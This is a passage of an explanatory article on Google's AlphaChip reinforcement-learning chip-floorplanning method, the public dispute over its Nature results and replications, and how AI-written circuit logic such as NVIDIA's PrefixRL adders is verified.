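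For the results in the 2021 paper, Google trained the network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then for up to six more hours on each new block. Without the extra training, the network can place a new block's macros in under a second, but the layouts are usually worse.

### Estimating the length of a wire

A net is a group of pins that the chip must connect electrically. AlphaChip estimates the length of wire a net needs by drawing the smallest upright rectangle around its pins and adding the rectangle's width and height. Chip designers call this sum the half-perimeter wire length.

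Suppose a net has pins at (0,0), (3,1) and (1,4). The horizontal positions run from 0 to 3 and the vertical ones from 0 to 4, so the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The formula in the 2021 paper adds 1 to each side and gives 9, but it adds the same amount wherever the pins are, so this doesn't affect which layout scores best.

In this case the estimate is exact if nothing blocks the wires. Chip wires normally run horizontally and vertically, and a junction at (1,1) reaches the three pins with wires of length 2, 2 and 3, a total of 7. With more pins, the estimate can be too low. For four pins at the corners of a square with sides of 4, the estimate is 8, but joining them takes at least 12 units of wire. AlphaChip partly corrects for this by multiplying each net's estimate by a factor that rises with the number of pins.

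The factor can't correct some other errors. The program assumes that every wire from a cluster starts at the cluster's centre, although the cell it connects to may be near the edge. The rectangle also leaves out detours around macros or in crowded areas.

Google accepted these errors because the estimates are fast and training requires tens of thousands of scored layouts. Commercial tools take a day per layout, so one machine would need 27 years to evaluate 10,000 of them. The estimates take five milliseconds each, or 50 seconds for all 10,000.

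The first version of the score measured only half-perimeter wire length. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini say they chose this measure because academic papers reported it, in *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in their new company. Goldie said the TPU engineers were "kind of angry" when they saw the results, because they wanted to know the wire length after routing, congestion, timing, power and area. One of the engineers, Mustafa Yazgan, then wrote a fast estimate of congestion for the score. The fault was corrected before any layout reached a chip.

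### From the floorplan to the factory

AlphaChip outputs a list of macro positions. Software shifts each macro slightly to line up with the wires that supply power. A commercial design tool then places the millions of standard cells around the macros, plans rough routes for the wires, and estimates whether signals will arrive on time.

Timing depends on the clock, a regular pulse that triggers the circuit to move data on. At one billion pulses per second, a signal has 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to get from one storage element to the next. If the slowest signal takes 1,084 picoseconds, it misses the deadline by 84 picoseconds. Engineers look at both the worst miss and the total of all misses.

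Small timing misses are normal at this stage because later steps can remove them. In Google's process, a layout was unusable if its worst timing miss was well above 150 picoseconds or if horizontal or vertical congestion exceeded 1%. Layouts from RePlAce, an academic placement program, failed this test on three of the five TPU blocks in the 2021 paper. When a layout fails, the designer can draw a new floorplan or ask the engineers who wrote the block's code to change that code.

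Next, the tool builds the clock tree, the branching network that carries the clock pulse across the block. If the pulse reaches two storage elements at very different times, data passing between them can arrive too late or too early. The tool usually fixes this by adding or resizing the small amplifiers along the branches, and the macros stay where they are.

Detailed routing replaces the rough routes with actual wires on several layers of metal. It reveals connections that the tool can't make without touching another wire or running too close to one. The tool first tries different routes, and engineers can then move some cells to make room. If the crowding is in a narrow channel between two macros, the floorplan may have to change.

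Once the layout includes the wires, engineers can calculate signal delays from the wires' actual shapes. They repeat the timing analysis for different temperatures, voltages and manufacturing conditions. A late signal may need a faster cell or a shorter route. If it stays late, the company can still sell the chip at a lower clock speed. A signal that arrives too early is more dangerous because it can overwrite data the circuit still needs, and slowing the clock doesn't help. Engineers usually fix it by adding a delay to the path.

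Power analysis shows where the supply voltage will sag when many cells switch at once, and where the current could gradually damage a wire. Engineers usually fix these problems by widening the power wires or putting more space between busy cells. Moving a large group of macros at this point would mean repeating most of the earlier work.

Another set of programs checks the shapes against the factory's rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires. A separate check compares the circuit formed by the shapes with the netlist. It can find a missing connection or an accidental short circuit, but it can't detect errors in the netlist's own logic.

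Rule violations can come from the description of a chip's components rather than from its layout. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) took layouts from several methods through commercial tools as far as routing and the rule check. On one test design, they found spacing errors in every layout, including one drawn by a human expert. The description of the memory macros had placed a no-wiring zone over some of the macros' own pins. No floorplan could have fixed this, so the macro description needed to change.

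Sign-off is the last round of timing, power, electrical and manufacturing-rule checks, on each block and on the whole chip. The engineers responsible must fix every remaining violation or accept it in writing as harmless. The company then tapes out the design, meaning it sends the final file to the factory. The factory makes masks, the stencils used to print each layer of the chip. A set of masks for an advanced chip costs millions of dollars.

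The first chips come back months later. Engineers run test patterns to separate manufacturing defects, which affect some chips, from design faults, which affect all of them. They also vary the voltage, temperature and clock speed to find where the chip stops working. A slower clock or a higher voltage can compensate for some layout faults. Others require a design change, and the company has to pay for at least some new masks and wait for another batch.

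For the first TPU with AlphaChip layouts, Google automated the process up to the placement of the standard cells, then sent the design to another company for the clock tree, detailed routing and further optimisation. Mirhoseini and colleagues call this standard practice. They don't report which faults the contractor found, or whether it had to move any macros.

### Where the score and the measured result part

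A layout can score better and still make a worse chip. Cheng and colleagues revised their study in 2025 to cover newer versions of Google's public code. One of their test designs was BlackParrot, an open-source four-core processor. The table compares a human expert's layout with AlphaChip's, using a 45-nanometre manufacturing process. Lower is better in every row, including AlphaChip's score, which is listed as a cost.

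| Measure | Human | AlphaChip |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated wire length (scaled) | 0.054 | 0.066 |
| Density | 1.158 | 0.755 |
| Congestion | 1.260 | 1.053 |
| Total cost | 1.263 | 0.970 |
| Wire length after routing | 25.9 m | 33.2 m |
| Worst timing miss | 97 ps | 230 ps |

The total score is the estimated wire length plus half the density and half the congestion. The human layout scored 30% worse, but after routing it needed 22% less wire, and its worst timing miss was less than half as large. It also had a shorter estimated wire length, but the penalties for density and congestion outweighed that advantage. Those penalties are meant to prevent wiring problems, yet the tool routed both layouts without breaking any manufacturing rules.

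Different weights might have ranked these two layouts correctly. Google's engineers say the weights need adjusting for older manufacturing processes such as this one, where wiring congestion is less likely. Choosing the weights is a human design decision, and people can only tell whether they chose well by measuring finished layouts.

A chip's timing is hard to predict from its total wire length. A circuit with two wires could be laid out with both wires 5 units long, or with one 1 unit long and the other 8. The second layout uses less wire, 9 units instead of 10, but it is slower if the 8-unit wire carries the signal with the least time to spare.

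Cheng and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran AlphaChip nine times on Ariane, a smaller open-source processor, in a 7-nanometre academic process. The costs varied by only about 3%, from 0.934 to 0.965, but the total timing miss ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Two layouts with costs of 0.964 and 0.965 had total misses of 355 and 164 nanoseconds.

They also ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of the same processor by cost and by measured results. For a randomly chosen pair, the layout with the lower cost also had the shorter routed wires about 70% of the time. It had the smaller worst timing miss only about 53% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. (These percentages come from the published rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.05, ignoring ties.)

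In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) had objected that an earlier version of this test used a single design on an old process and left out layouts with poor scores. They also pointed out that most of the correlations were still positive. The newer test uses a more modern process but again covers one design and only layouts with fairly good scores. A score can separate terrible layouts from decent ones and still be useless for ranking the decent ones. Such a score would be good enough for training, provided engineers measure several of the best layouts with full tools before they choose one.

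Other placement methods have the same problem. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) put 20 circuits through the whole process with six of them in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. They found that the usual intermediate scores correlated only weakly with final speed, power and area. Many earlier academic studies had stopped at the intermediate scores, partly because the public test circuits lacked information that later tools need, such as descriptions of the parts used to build a clock tree.

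### Google's comparison with its own engineers

The 2021 paper compares AlphaChip's layouts for five TPU blocks with the layouts human engineers had made for the previous TPU. Each cell of the table gives the human result first and AlphaChip's second.

| Block | Wire (m) | Power (W) | Worst timing miss (ps) | Total timing miss (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.12, 51.29 | 3.74, 3.59 | 136, 84 | 47.6, 23.3 |
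| 2 | 62.92, 59.11 | 3.56, 3.13 | 75, 59 | 98.1, 170 |
| 3 | 20.74, 20.80 | 1.42, 1.38 | 18, 11 | 0.2, 2.2 |
| 4 | 29.16, 28.50 | 2.17, 2.21 | 58, 52 | 17.9, 0.7 |
| 5 | 37.99, 36.59 | 3.23, 3.28 | 107, 68 | 97.2, 141.0 |

On average, AlphaChip's layouts used about 2% less wire and 3% less power than the human designers' layouts, with much of both gains coming from block 2. AlphaChip had a smaller worst timing miss on all five blocks but a larger total timing miss on three. It used less wire on two of those three, blocks 2 and 5, so in Google's own results too, a layout with less wire can have a larger total timing miss.

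The biggest difference was time. AlphaChip took less than six hours per block, not counting the earlier training, while the human designers worked over several months. Even if the layouts were equally good, the time saved would be valuable because engineers could try more versions of a block before the deadline.

All of these figures are estimates a design tool made after placing the cells and sketching the routes. Google did not publish results from after detailed routing or from finished chips. The TPU engineers supplied the figures for their own layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the tool. The blocks are confidential, so nobody outside Google can repeat the comparison.

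### Which chips use the layouts

Goldie and colleagues say Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in TPU v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. They say Google also adopted seven for Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor, in March 2024, and they mention other Alphabet chips that they can't yet name.

These numbers count the blocks AlphaChip laid out, but Google hasn't given the total number of blocks in each chip alongside them, so they don't show what share of a TPU it laid out. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) says the share grew with each generation, as did the average reduction in wire length compared with the TPU team's layouts. Wire length is easier to compare than most measures, but a reduction doesn't show how much faster or more efficient the finished chip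 is.

Marini (2025) says in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* that AlphaChip produced superior layouts for the last three TPU generations, including Ironwood, the seventh, but gives no number of blocks and no measurements. The inventors count four generations, probably because they treat v5e and v5p as separate, as Google DeepMind did in 2024. Google has since previewed an eighth generation, split into two designs, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*.

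MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs phone chips, is the main outside user Google names. Google DeepMind says MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips and improve their power, performance and area. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip letting researchers train AI*, these include the Dimensity Flagship 5G, used in Samsung phones. In Google's announcement, MediaTek says it uses the technique "in combination with the industry's best practices". That could mean anything from small changes to AlphaChip's layouts to a largely different process, and the statement includes no figures.

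Google's cloud customers use TPUs, so it is clear that the chips exist and work. But outsiders can't confirm which blocks have AlphaChip layouts, when each one taped out or how it compared with the human alternative. The only sources for those details are Google, its current and former employees, and in one case MediaTek.

### Who chose the layouts

According to Goldie's account on Sequoia Capital's site, every TPU block has an owner, either an engineer or a small team, who takes the blame if anything goes wrong. The owners made their own layouts with commercial tools, and the researchers then showed them AlphaChip's. Each owner decided which layout to use.

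The owners had reasons to refuse AlphaChip's layouts. AlphaChip often arranged the macros in curves or rings around the standard cells, while people tend to line them up neatly. Goldie said human designers would have found such shapes too complex or too risky to attempt. An engineer who picked one of these layouts took responsibility for it and might also seem to admit that their own was worse. The researchers showed the team new data every week for about two years. Goldie and colleagues say the team remained reluctant for a long time, even after AlphaChip scored better on the measurements.

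In May 2020, Google ran a blind comparison on 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the engineer responsible ranked layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and commercial tools by their final measurements, without knowing which was which. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip's layout came first most often, followed by the human experts'. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. Google hasn't published the blocks, the measurements or the score against the human experts.

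The blind ranking helped guard against loyalty to one's own work and pressure to support a colleague's research. It still compared only tool results, because none of the competing layouts had been manufactured.

Goldie said AlphaChip had to beat the human layout on every measurement before an owner would choose it. Engineers applying that rule strictly would have rejected AlphaChip's layouts for all five blocks in the 2021 paper, since each was worse than the human layout on at least one measurement. Perhaps the later layouts were better, or the rule was looser in practice than she remembers. A strict rule would protect the chip, but it would also discard layouts that used slightly more wire but much less power.

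Software also edited AlphaChip's output. AlphaChip positioned each macro but did not determine whether to flip it, so Google added a second program for that. The program used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps mostly those that improve the score. It shortened the wires by about another 1% and brought the average running time to eight hours. Google later replaced it with a simpler program that takes a few minutes. The published layouts in production were therefore made by AlphaChip, these programs and the commercial tools that placed everything else.

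### What the finished chips can show

Mirhoseini told Sequoia Capital that the first chip with AlphaChip layouts came back from the factory and was "actually working". She called this a big milestone because a fault the AI had missed could have been very costly. Neither she nor Google has published the tests on those first chips or said whether any block needed repair.

Several generations of TPUs are in daily use, so the layouts probably contained no fault serious enough to stop the chips from working. Their use is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip improved on the human designs. Each new TPU also has a different architecture, and often a newer manufacturing process, so nobody can tell from its speed how much a few dozen floorplans contributed. To measure that directly, Google would have to manufacture the same block with both layouts and test them side by side. It has little commercial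 reason to spend millions of dollars on a layout it has already decided not to use.

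## The dispute over Google's chip-layout results

In the AlphaChip paper, published in *Nature* in June 2021, Google's researchers claimed that the method's layouts matched or beat those of human designers. They also reported that AlphaChip beat two automatic methods, the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing, which improves a layout through random changes.

People inside and outside Google have disputed these claims ever since. A company committee, a scientific journal, a university group and a California court have each examined part of the dispute, but they did not all address the same question.

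### The study inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a machine-learning researcher at Google, led an internal team that tested the method against stronger competing methods. In October 2020 he warned that Google "could be charged with fraud" if it kept telling business partners that its methods beat competitors' methods. This account comes from a 2023 court ruling that *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) quotes at length. Google gave Chatterjee a written warning in April 2021 for his tone and making "uncredible claims of fraud". *Nature* published the paper two months later.

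Chatterjee's team argued in a draft called "Stronger Baselines" that Google had compared AlphaChip with a weak version of simulated annealing. Google's version could swap, shift and mirror macros. The team added two more kinds of move, used a better starting arrangement, and gave both methods the same computing time. Annealing then usually scored better than AlphaChip. The team also ran tests on 17 public circuits from IBM. On one, AlphaChip's layout needed about 60% more wire than RePlAce's, which Markov attributes to the coarse grid on which AlphaChip places macros.

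In February 2022 a Google committee refused permission to publish the draft. The draft's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments", according to a court declaration that Goldie and colleagues quote. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the draft reported and beat the improved annealing. If so, Chatterjee's team had not run AlphaChip well. But the committee was judging its own company's technology, and Chatterjee alleges that its chairs reported to Jeff Dean, a senior author of the *Nature* paper.

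Google fired Chatterjee on 23 March 2022, allegedly because he had threatened to take his suspicions to the chief executive and the board. The company had the TPU blocks, the AlphaChip code and both teams' versions of annealing, so it could have run a better comparison than anyone has since. It published neither the draft nor the committee's reasoning. Outsiders know about them from a leaked copy and court filings.

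### What the lawsuit can decide

Chatterjee sued Google for wrongful dismissal under California's whistleblower law, and in August 2023 Judge Frederick Chung let the case go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the ruling is not evidence about AlphaChip.

A verdict in Chatterjee's case might not be much evidence about which method makes better layouts, because the law can protect an employee who reasonably but wrongly believed that the company was breaking the law. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's declaration that Chatterjee admitted he had no evidence for his suspicion of fraud. That matters to whether his belief was reasonable, but not to which method is better. There seems to be no public record of a final outcome.

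### The first outside replication

According to the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, the *Nature* paper included a promise to provide its code "upon reasonable request". Google released a version in January 2022 without the TPU blocks. It supplied two important parts, one that calculates the score and one that positions the clusters of small cells, only as compiled programs, which outsiders could run but not read.

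A group at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, worked out what those two programs did and wrote its own versions. Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written a favourable commentary to go with it, and he was also one of the inventors of RePlAce.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested three open-source designs: Ariane, with 133 macros, BlackParrot, with 220, and MemPool Group, with 324. They prepared each design for 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, giving six test cases. They then completed routing on layouts from AlphaChip, annealing, human experts, Cadence's commercial placement tool and two other programs. Google's published comparison had stopped before detailed routing.

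Annealing's layouts scored better than AlphaChip's in four of the six tests and used less wire in five, but AlphaChip's missed their timing targets by a smaller total in four. Cadence's tool used less wire than AlphaChip in all six. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip's layout used 36.8 metres of wire, the human expert's used 25.9 and Cadence's used 23.1. On the 17 IBM circuits, annealing scored better than AlphaChip every time, and RePlAce scored better than both.

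Goldie and colleagues reply that even this "hamstrung" AlphaChip outperformed RePlAce in the main tests. RePlAce completed only four of the six. AlphaChip scored better in all four but used more wire in three.

### The objections, and a second attempt

AlphaChip's two lead authors objected to the UCSD replication in March 2023 and set out their case more fully with Dean in November 2024. They also pointed out that the UCSD paper was invited and had not been peer reviewed. The UCSD group then ran a larger study, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

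| Point | 2023 replication | AlphaChip authors' objection | 2025 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | None | This removed the method's main advantage | Used Google's network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Computing | 26 programs collecting training data, 8 graphics processors | Google used 512 and 16 | 256 and 8 |
| Training length | 200 rounds | Training stopped too early | 400 rounds, with more attempts at large designs that failed |
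| Starting positions from commercial tools | Reduced wire by 7–10% | The test was faulty, and a TPU block showed no effect | No benefit |
| Chip generation | 45 and 12 nm | Google works at 7 nm and below | Added 7 nm designs |
| Test data | Open designs, but some processed files not shared | Nobody could repeat the results | Data and scripts published |
| Commercial software | One version of Cadence's tool | Newer than AlphaChip, and perhaps based on it | Added two earlier versions |

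The objection about pre-training turned out to be partly right. Goldie and colleagues compare the 2023 test to judging AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, by a version that had never seen a game. Cheng and colleagues reply that Google's own instructions for Ariane said training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. In the 2025 study, pre-training made little difference on Ariane but a large one on BlackParrot. At 45 nanometres, the pre-trained network's layout used 33.2 metres of wire, while training from scratch with the same code gave 47.8. The pre-trained network also succeeded on two large designs where training from scratch failed completely. But 33.2 metres is only 10% less wire than in the 2023 result, and still well above what the human expert needed.

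The smaller computing budget probably mattered less. Cheng and colleagues cite a follow-up paper by Google researchers indicating that more data collectors speed up training without changing the final quality. The paper also recommends using eight graphics processors. AlphaChip was still expensive. At the rental prices the group quotes, the pre-trained run on BlackParrot cost about $2,100 and took 64 hours, while annealing cost about $36 and took 11 hours. Cadence's tool finished in 20 minutes. A chip company would gladly pay $2,100 for a better layout, so the cost is a disadvantage only if AlphaChip's layouts are no better.

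Longer training did not make AlphaChip reliable. On one design, the group ran the same code twice on the same machine with the same settings, and only one run reached a good layout.

Goldie and colleagues had a stronger case on the starting positions. Google had used rough positions from a commercial tool to even out the sizes of the clusters of small cells. In 2023 the UCSD group tested the effect by piling every component onto a single point, which Goldie and colleagues say produced useless clusters. When they instead skipped the evening-out step on a TPU block, the wire length changed by less than 1%. In the 2025 study, four runs without useful starting positions all gave slightly shorter wires than the normal run, so the 2023 finding did not hold up with the newer code. The *Nature* paper had still not reported this step, so readers could not tell whether it mattered.

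The critics' work also had a reproducibility problem. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for the processed files behind the 2023 results. Cheng and colleagues now acknowledge that they can't regenerate the clustered versions of those files because the clustering program produces a different result each time. They have since written software that makes the program's random choices repeatable.

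The second study falls furthest short on chip generation. One of its 7-nanometre tests used an academic model of a process, not one that a factory uses. The other used a version of Ariane, the only design Google has released for a real 7-nanometre process. Google's files lack the information needed for routing, so the group could compare only estimated wire lengths, which were 0.94 metres for AlphaChip, 0.80 for annealing and 0.75 for Cadence.

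Google has said that it used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros, so Cheng and colleagues also joined four copies of the Ariane processor to make a design with 532. Annealing needed 12% less wire than AlphaChip on this design. The group lists the remaining gap on this point as "None", which is too generous to their own work because four copies of a small processor are a poor substitute for a TPU block.

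### Results with Google's pre-trained network

The 2025 study took nine layouts from each method through routing, covering the same three designs in three manufacturing processes. This table shows how often each competitor beat the pre-trained AlphaChip.

| Competitor | Less wire | Smaller total timing miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| RePlAce (2024 version) | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
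| Cadence's tool | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Human experts | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

AlphaChip did best against annealing on timing, winning five of nine tests. Cheng and colleagues report six in their text, but their table shows five. The nine tests also cover only three designs, so they are less informative than tests of nine different designs would be. For example, BlackParrot's human layout beats AlphaChip's in every process, but all three results may be due to one feature of BlackParrot rather than being independent evidence about AlphaChip.

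Results from earlier versions of Cadence's tool count against the suggestion that it might have copied AlphaChip. On Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre process, version 19.1, which predates the *Nature* paper, used 13% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip, though its total timing miss was somewhat larger, at 129 nanoseconds compared with 105.

These results are good evidence that the public version of AlphaChip does not generally beat older methods on public designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims. Goldie and colleagues say that another Google team reproduced the results while preparing the code for release. That supports the numbers Google reported for AlphaChip, but it doesn't show that the competing methods were tested fairly.

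### Nature's two reviews

*Nature*'s reviewers noticed the main gap before publication. Markov reports that Kahng, as the third reviewer, asked for results on the IBM circuits, and that acceptance depended on the release of code and data. *Nature* published the paper without the IBM results, seven months before Google released any code. The journal had the most power to demand a fair comparison before it accepted the paper.

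On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added a note saying that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that its editors were investigating. Kahng withdrew his commentary at about the same time. The journal sent the paper through a second peer review and finished its investigation in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote Karl Ziemelis, its chief physical sciences editor, as telling the authors that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Google released its pre-trained network in August 2024. The next month *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum describing parts of the method that the paper had left out, including the use of starting positions.

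Goldie and colleagues say the journal found "entirely in our favor", which fairly describes its decision not to correct or retract the paper. But the paper's figures can all be accurate even if a better version of annealing would have outperformed Google's method. The addendum contained no new comparison of the methods, and *Nature* did not publicly explain how it had dealt with the 2023 replication.

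The journal was also poorly placed to judge the allegations of fraud. Ziemelis said of an unrelated scandal that the researchers' own institution should investigate possible misconduct. For AlphaChip, that institution was Google, which had already rejected Chatterjee's complaint and then fired him.

### Markov's critique

Igor Markov, an expert on chip layout, first posted his critique in June 2023. A version appeared in Communications of the ACM in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He compared Chatterjee's draft with the 2023 replication and argued that their similar conclusions made both more believable.

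The two studies were not fully independent. Markov co-wrote Chatterjee's draft, and Kahng had supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov also works for Synopsys, which sells software that competes with AlphaChip. He discloses all of this in the April 2024 version of his preprint. Goldie and colleagues complain that the published article mentioned neither his co-authorship nor his job. The magazine's publisher later attached an expression of concern to the article, and in 2026 it was still investigating what he had disclosed.

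These connections are a reason to check the results, and other researchers have checked some of them. Cheng and colleagues thank several people outside their group, including a reviewer, for independently reproducing their annealing results.

Some of Markov's technical points don't depend on either study. For example, the *Nature* paper gave final measurements such as power and timing for the human layouts but not for those made by annealing, so readers could not compare AlphaChip with annealing on those measurements. He also cites an open 2023 contest with 198 hidden test designs, in which the top six teams used traditional optimisation and no machine learning. Google did not enter. The contest penalised slow programs, so its results are weak evidence of the quality AlphaChip could reach with more time.

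Markov goes further and accuses the *Nature* authors of cherry-picking and misreporting, which they deny. The public evidence doesn't establish either charge. Researchers who put years into their own method and a few weeks into competing methods can produce a misleading comparison without intending to deceive.

### A working layout and a better one

The AlphaChip layouts in Google's chips passed sign-off before manufacturing, and Google's defenders often point out that the chips work. Sign-off compares a layout with fixed limits, not with other layouts, so it can't show whether a better one was possible. For example, if a block may draw up to 4 watts, a layout that draws 3.9 watts passes even if another would have drawn 3.5.

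Passing sign-off and running reliably for years show that a chip works, which is what customers care about most. The *Nature* paper also claimed that its method was better than others. To test that, somebody has to run the competing methods on the same block, with similar care, and measure the results.

Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed in order to support its own technology. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers would not accept worse layouts to help a research paper. They are probably right about the engineers' motives. But an engineer who chooses the best layout available can still miss a better one if nobody ran a strong version of simulated annealing on that block.

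Google's blind test of May 2020 is better evidence for AlphaChip than its use in production, because engineers compared competing layouts of the same TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat a commercial tool 13 to 4. If the two were equally good, AlphaChip would do at least that well only about 2.5% of the time. Its win over the other tool is even less likely to have happened by chance.

That leaves a conflict with the UCSD results, in which a commercial tool used less wire every time. TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip better than the open designs do, especially since its network trained on other TPU blocks. Google's staff may have set up the commercial tools badly. Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google got better results from commercial tools before it submitted the paper. Or Google's engineers may have cared more about timing than wire. The published evidence can't distinguish between these explanations,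 because Google hasn't released the TPU blocks.

### What a shared test would settle

Without a shared test on modern designs, outsiders can't tell whether AlphaChip beats a well-run commercial tool or strong simulated annealing on the kind of block Google builds. They also can't tell how much of its performance on those blocks comes from training on similar ones, which would matter to any company with different chips, or whether Google's current version is better than the public one. Goldie and colleagues say Google no longer uses the starting positions in its production process.

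Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results in 2024 and did not get them. A critic quoted in the magazine's report conceded, "People cannot say the claims are wrong." Google's researchers have published some results on public designs. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021) compared an extended version of the method with academic programs on public test circuits. Markov objects that the paper claimed better scores but not better measurements of the finished layout.

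Later research hasn't filled the gap. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven other learning-based methods, but Cheng and colleagues complain that papers on such methods mostly use old contest circuits and don't measure the layouts after routing. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues that a score learned from human experts' layouts would suit the task better, since layout quality depends on many things besides wire length, but such a score would need the same test.

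A fair contest would need designs that neither side had trained on or tuned for, prepared for a current manufacturing process. Each side would run its own method within an agreed limit on computing, and a third party would measure every layout after routing. Trade secrets are the main obstacle. Chip manufacturers restrict access to details of their processes, and the UCSD group had to publish its 12-nanometre results as ratios to protect the manufacturer's data. A neutral laboratory could hold the designs under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. Google could also start with the five blocks from the *Nature* paper, which belong to a TPU now several generations old.

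## Machine-written circuit logic and the proof that it works

AlphaChip moves a circuit's parts around without changing what they compute, so a poor layout usually makes the chip slower, larger or less power-efficient. A fault in the logic, however, makes the chip give wrong answers. These may occur only for a few unusual inputs, so the fault may go unnoticed until long after customers have bought the chip.

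AI systems now write some of the code that describes a chip's logic, in languages such as Verilog. At first they changed small arithmetic circuits, but by 2026 agents built on language models were writing whole processors.

### Simulation and coverage

In simulation, a program calculates what the circuit would output for chosen inputs. Engineers compare these outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that calculates the correct outputs.

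Take the carry in binary addition. In each column, the circuit adds two digits, *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the column on the right. It should carry a 1 to the left if at least two of the three are 1:

carry = (*a* AND *b*) OR (*b* AND *c*) OR (*a* AND *c*)

If a designer forgets the last term, the circuit is wrong for just one of the eight possible inputs, *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1.

Engineers use test coverage to judge how thoroughly they have tested a design. They may count the lines of code that have run, the signals that have been both 0 and 1, or the listed situations that have occurred. None of these counts shows that the untested cases work. If someone tests the faulty carry with the inputs 000, 110 and 011, every line runs, every signal takes both values, and all three answers are right.

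Trying all eight inputs would expose the fault, but a 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. At a billion pairs per second, testing them all would take about 10^22 years. Random tests find common faults quickly but hardly ever find rare ones. For example, a fault might appear only when a carry starts in the lowest bit and travels through all 63 others. One random pair in 2^65 does this, so at a billion pairs per second the fault would take about 1,200 years on average to appear. An engineer who thinks of this case can test it with a single sum, by adding 1 to the largest 64-bit number, but simulation is least likely to catch the faults that nobody thought of.

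### Equivalence checking

Formal equivalence checking covers every input without trying them one by one. Engineers feed the same inputs to a trusted circuit and a new one, and join each pair of matching outputs with an exclusive-or gate, which gives 1 only when its two inputs differ. A solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a logical formula, then looks for an input *x* that makes any of these gates give 1:

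(*f*₁(*x*) ⊕ *g*₁(*x*)) OR (*f*₂(*x*) ⊕ *g*₂(*x*)) OR … = 1

Here *f* and *g* are the outputs of the two circuits and ⊕ is exclusive-or. Any such input the solver finds is an exact example of the fault, and a proof that none exists means the circuits agree on every input. For the faulty carry, the solver would return 1, 0, 1. It would find no difference between the correct carry and (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND (*a* ⊕ *b*)), which computes the same function with different gates.

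Solvers save work by looking for pairs of points, one in each circuit, whose values always match. Once a solver has proved a match, it can reuse the result in the next step. Adders have many of these pairs, such as the carries into each column. Two multipliers built in different ways may have few, and the solver can run out of time without an answer. Engineers then have to break the problem into smaller proofs.

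Circuits with memory are harder to check because their outputs also depend on earlier inputs. If both versions store the same values in the same places, the tool can pair up the storage elements and check that each pair always receives the same next value. Chip companies routinely do this to confirm that synthesis has not changed the logic. If a redesign stores different values or finishes in fewer clock cycles, the tool can't pair the storage elements this way, and the proof becomes harder.

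### PrefixRL's adders

Adders are slow mainly because of the carry, which may have to travel from one end of the number to the other. Designers speed it up by working on groups of neighbouring bits. For each group, the circuit calculates whether the group creates a carry (*G*) and whether it passes on an incoming one (*P*). It then combines two adjacent groups:

*G* = *G*(left) OR (*P*(left) AND *G*(right))

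*P* = *P*(left) AND *P*(right)

The circuit can combine the groups in many orders and still get the same sum. Working from right to left through 64 bits takes 63 steps but few gates. Combining many groups at once takes as few as six steps but needs more gates and wires. There are far too many arrangements in between to try them all.

*PrefixRL* (2022), by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, used reinforcement learning to search for good arrangements of the combining steps in an adder. A neural network adds or removes one step at a time. Other software repairs the arrangement so that it still adds correctly, converts it into gates and runs a synthesis tool that optimises them. The network is rewarded for the resulting improvement in area and delay. The researchers trained separate networks that gave different priority to area and delay, to get designs ranging from small to fast.

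The reward came from a synthesised circuit, so it was much closer to the real goal than AlphaChip's estimate of wire length, but it took a lot of computation. According to NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, synthesising one 64-bit adder took about 35 seconds, and training for that size used more than 32,000 hours of graphics-processor time.

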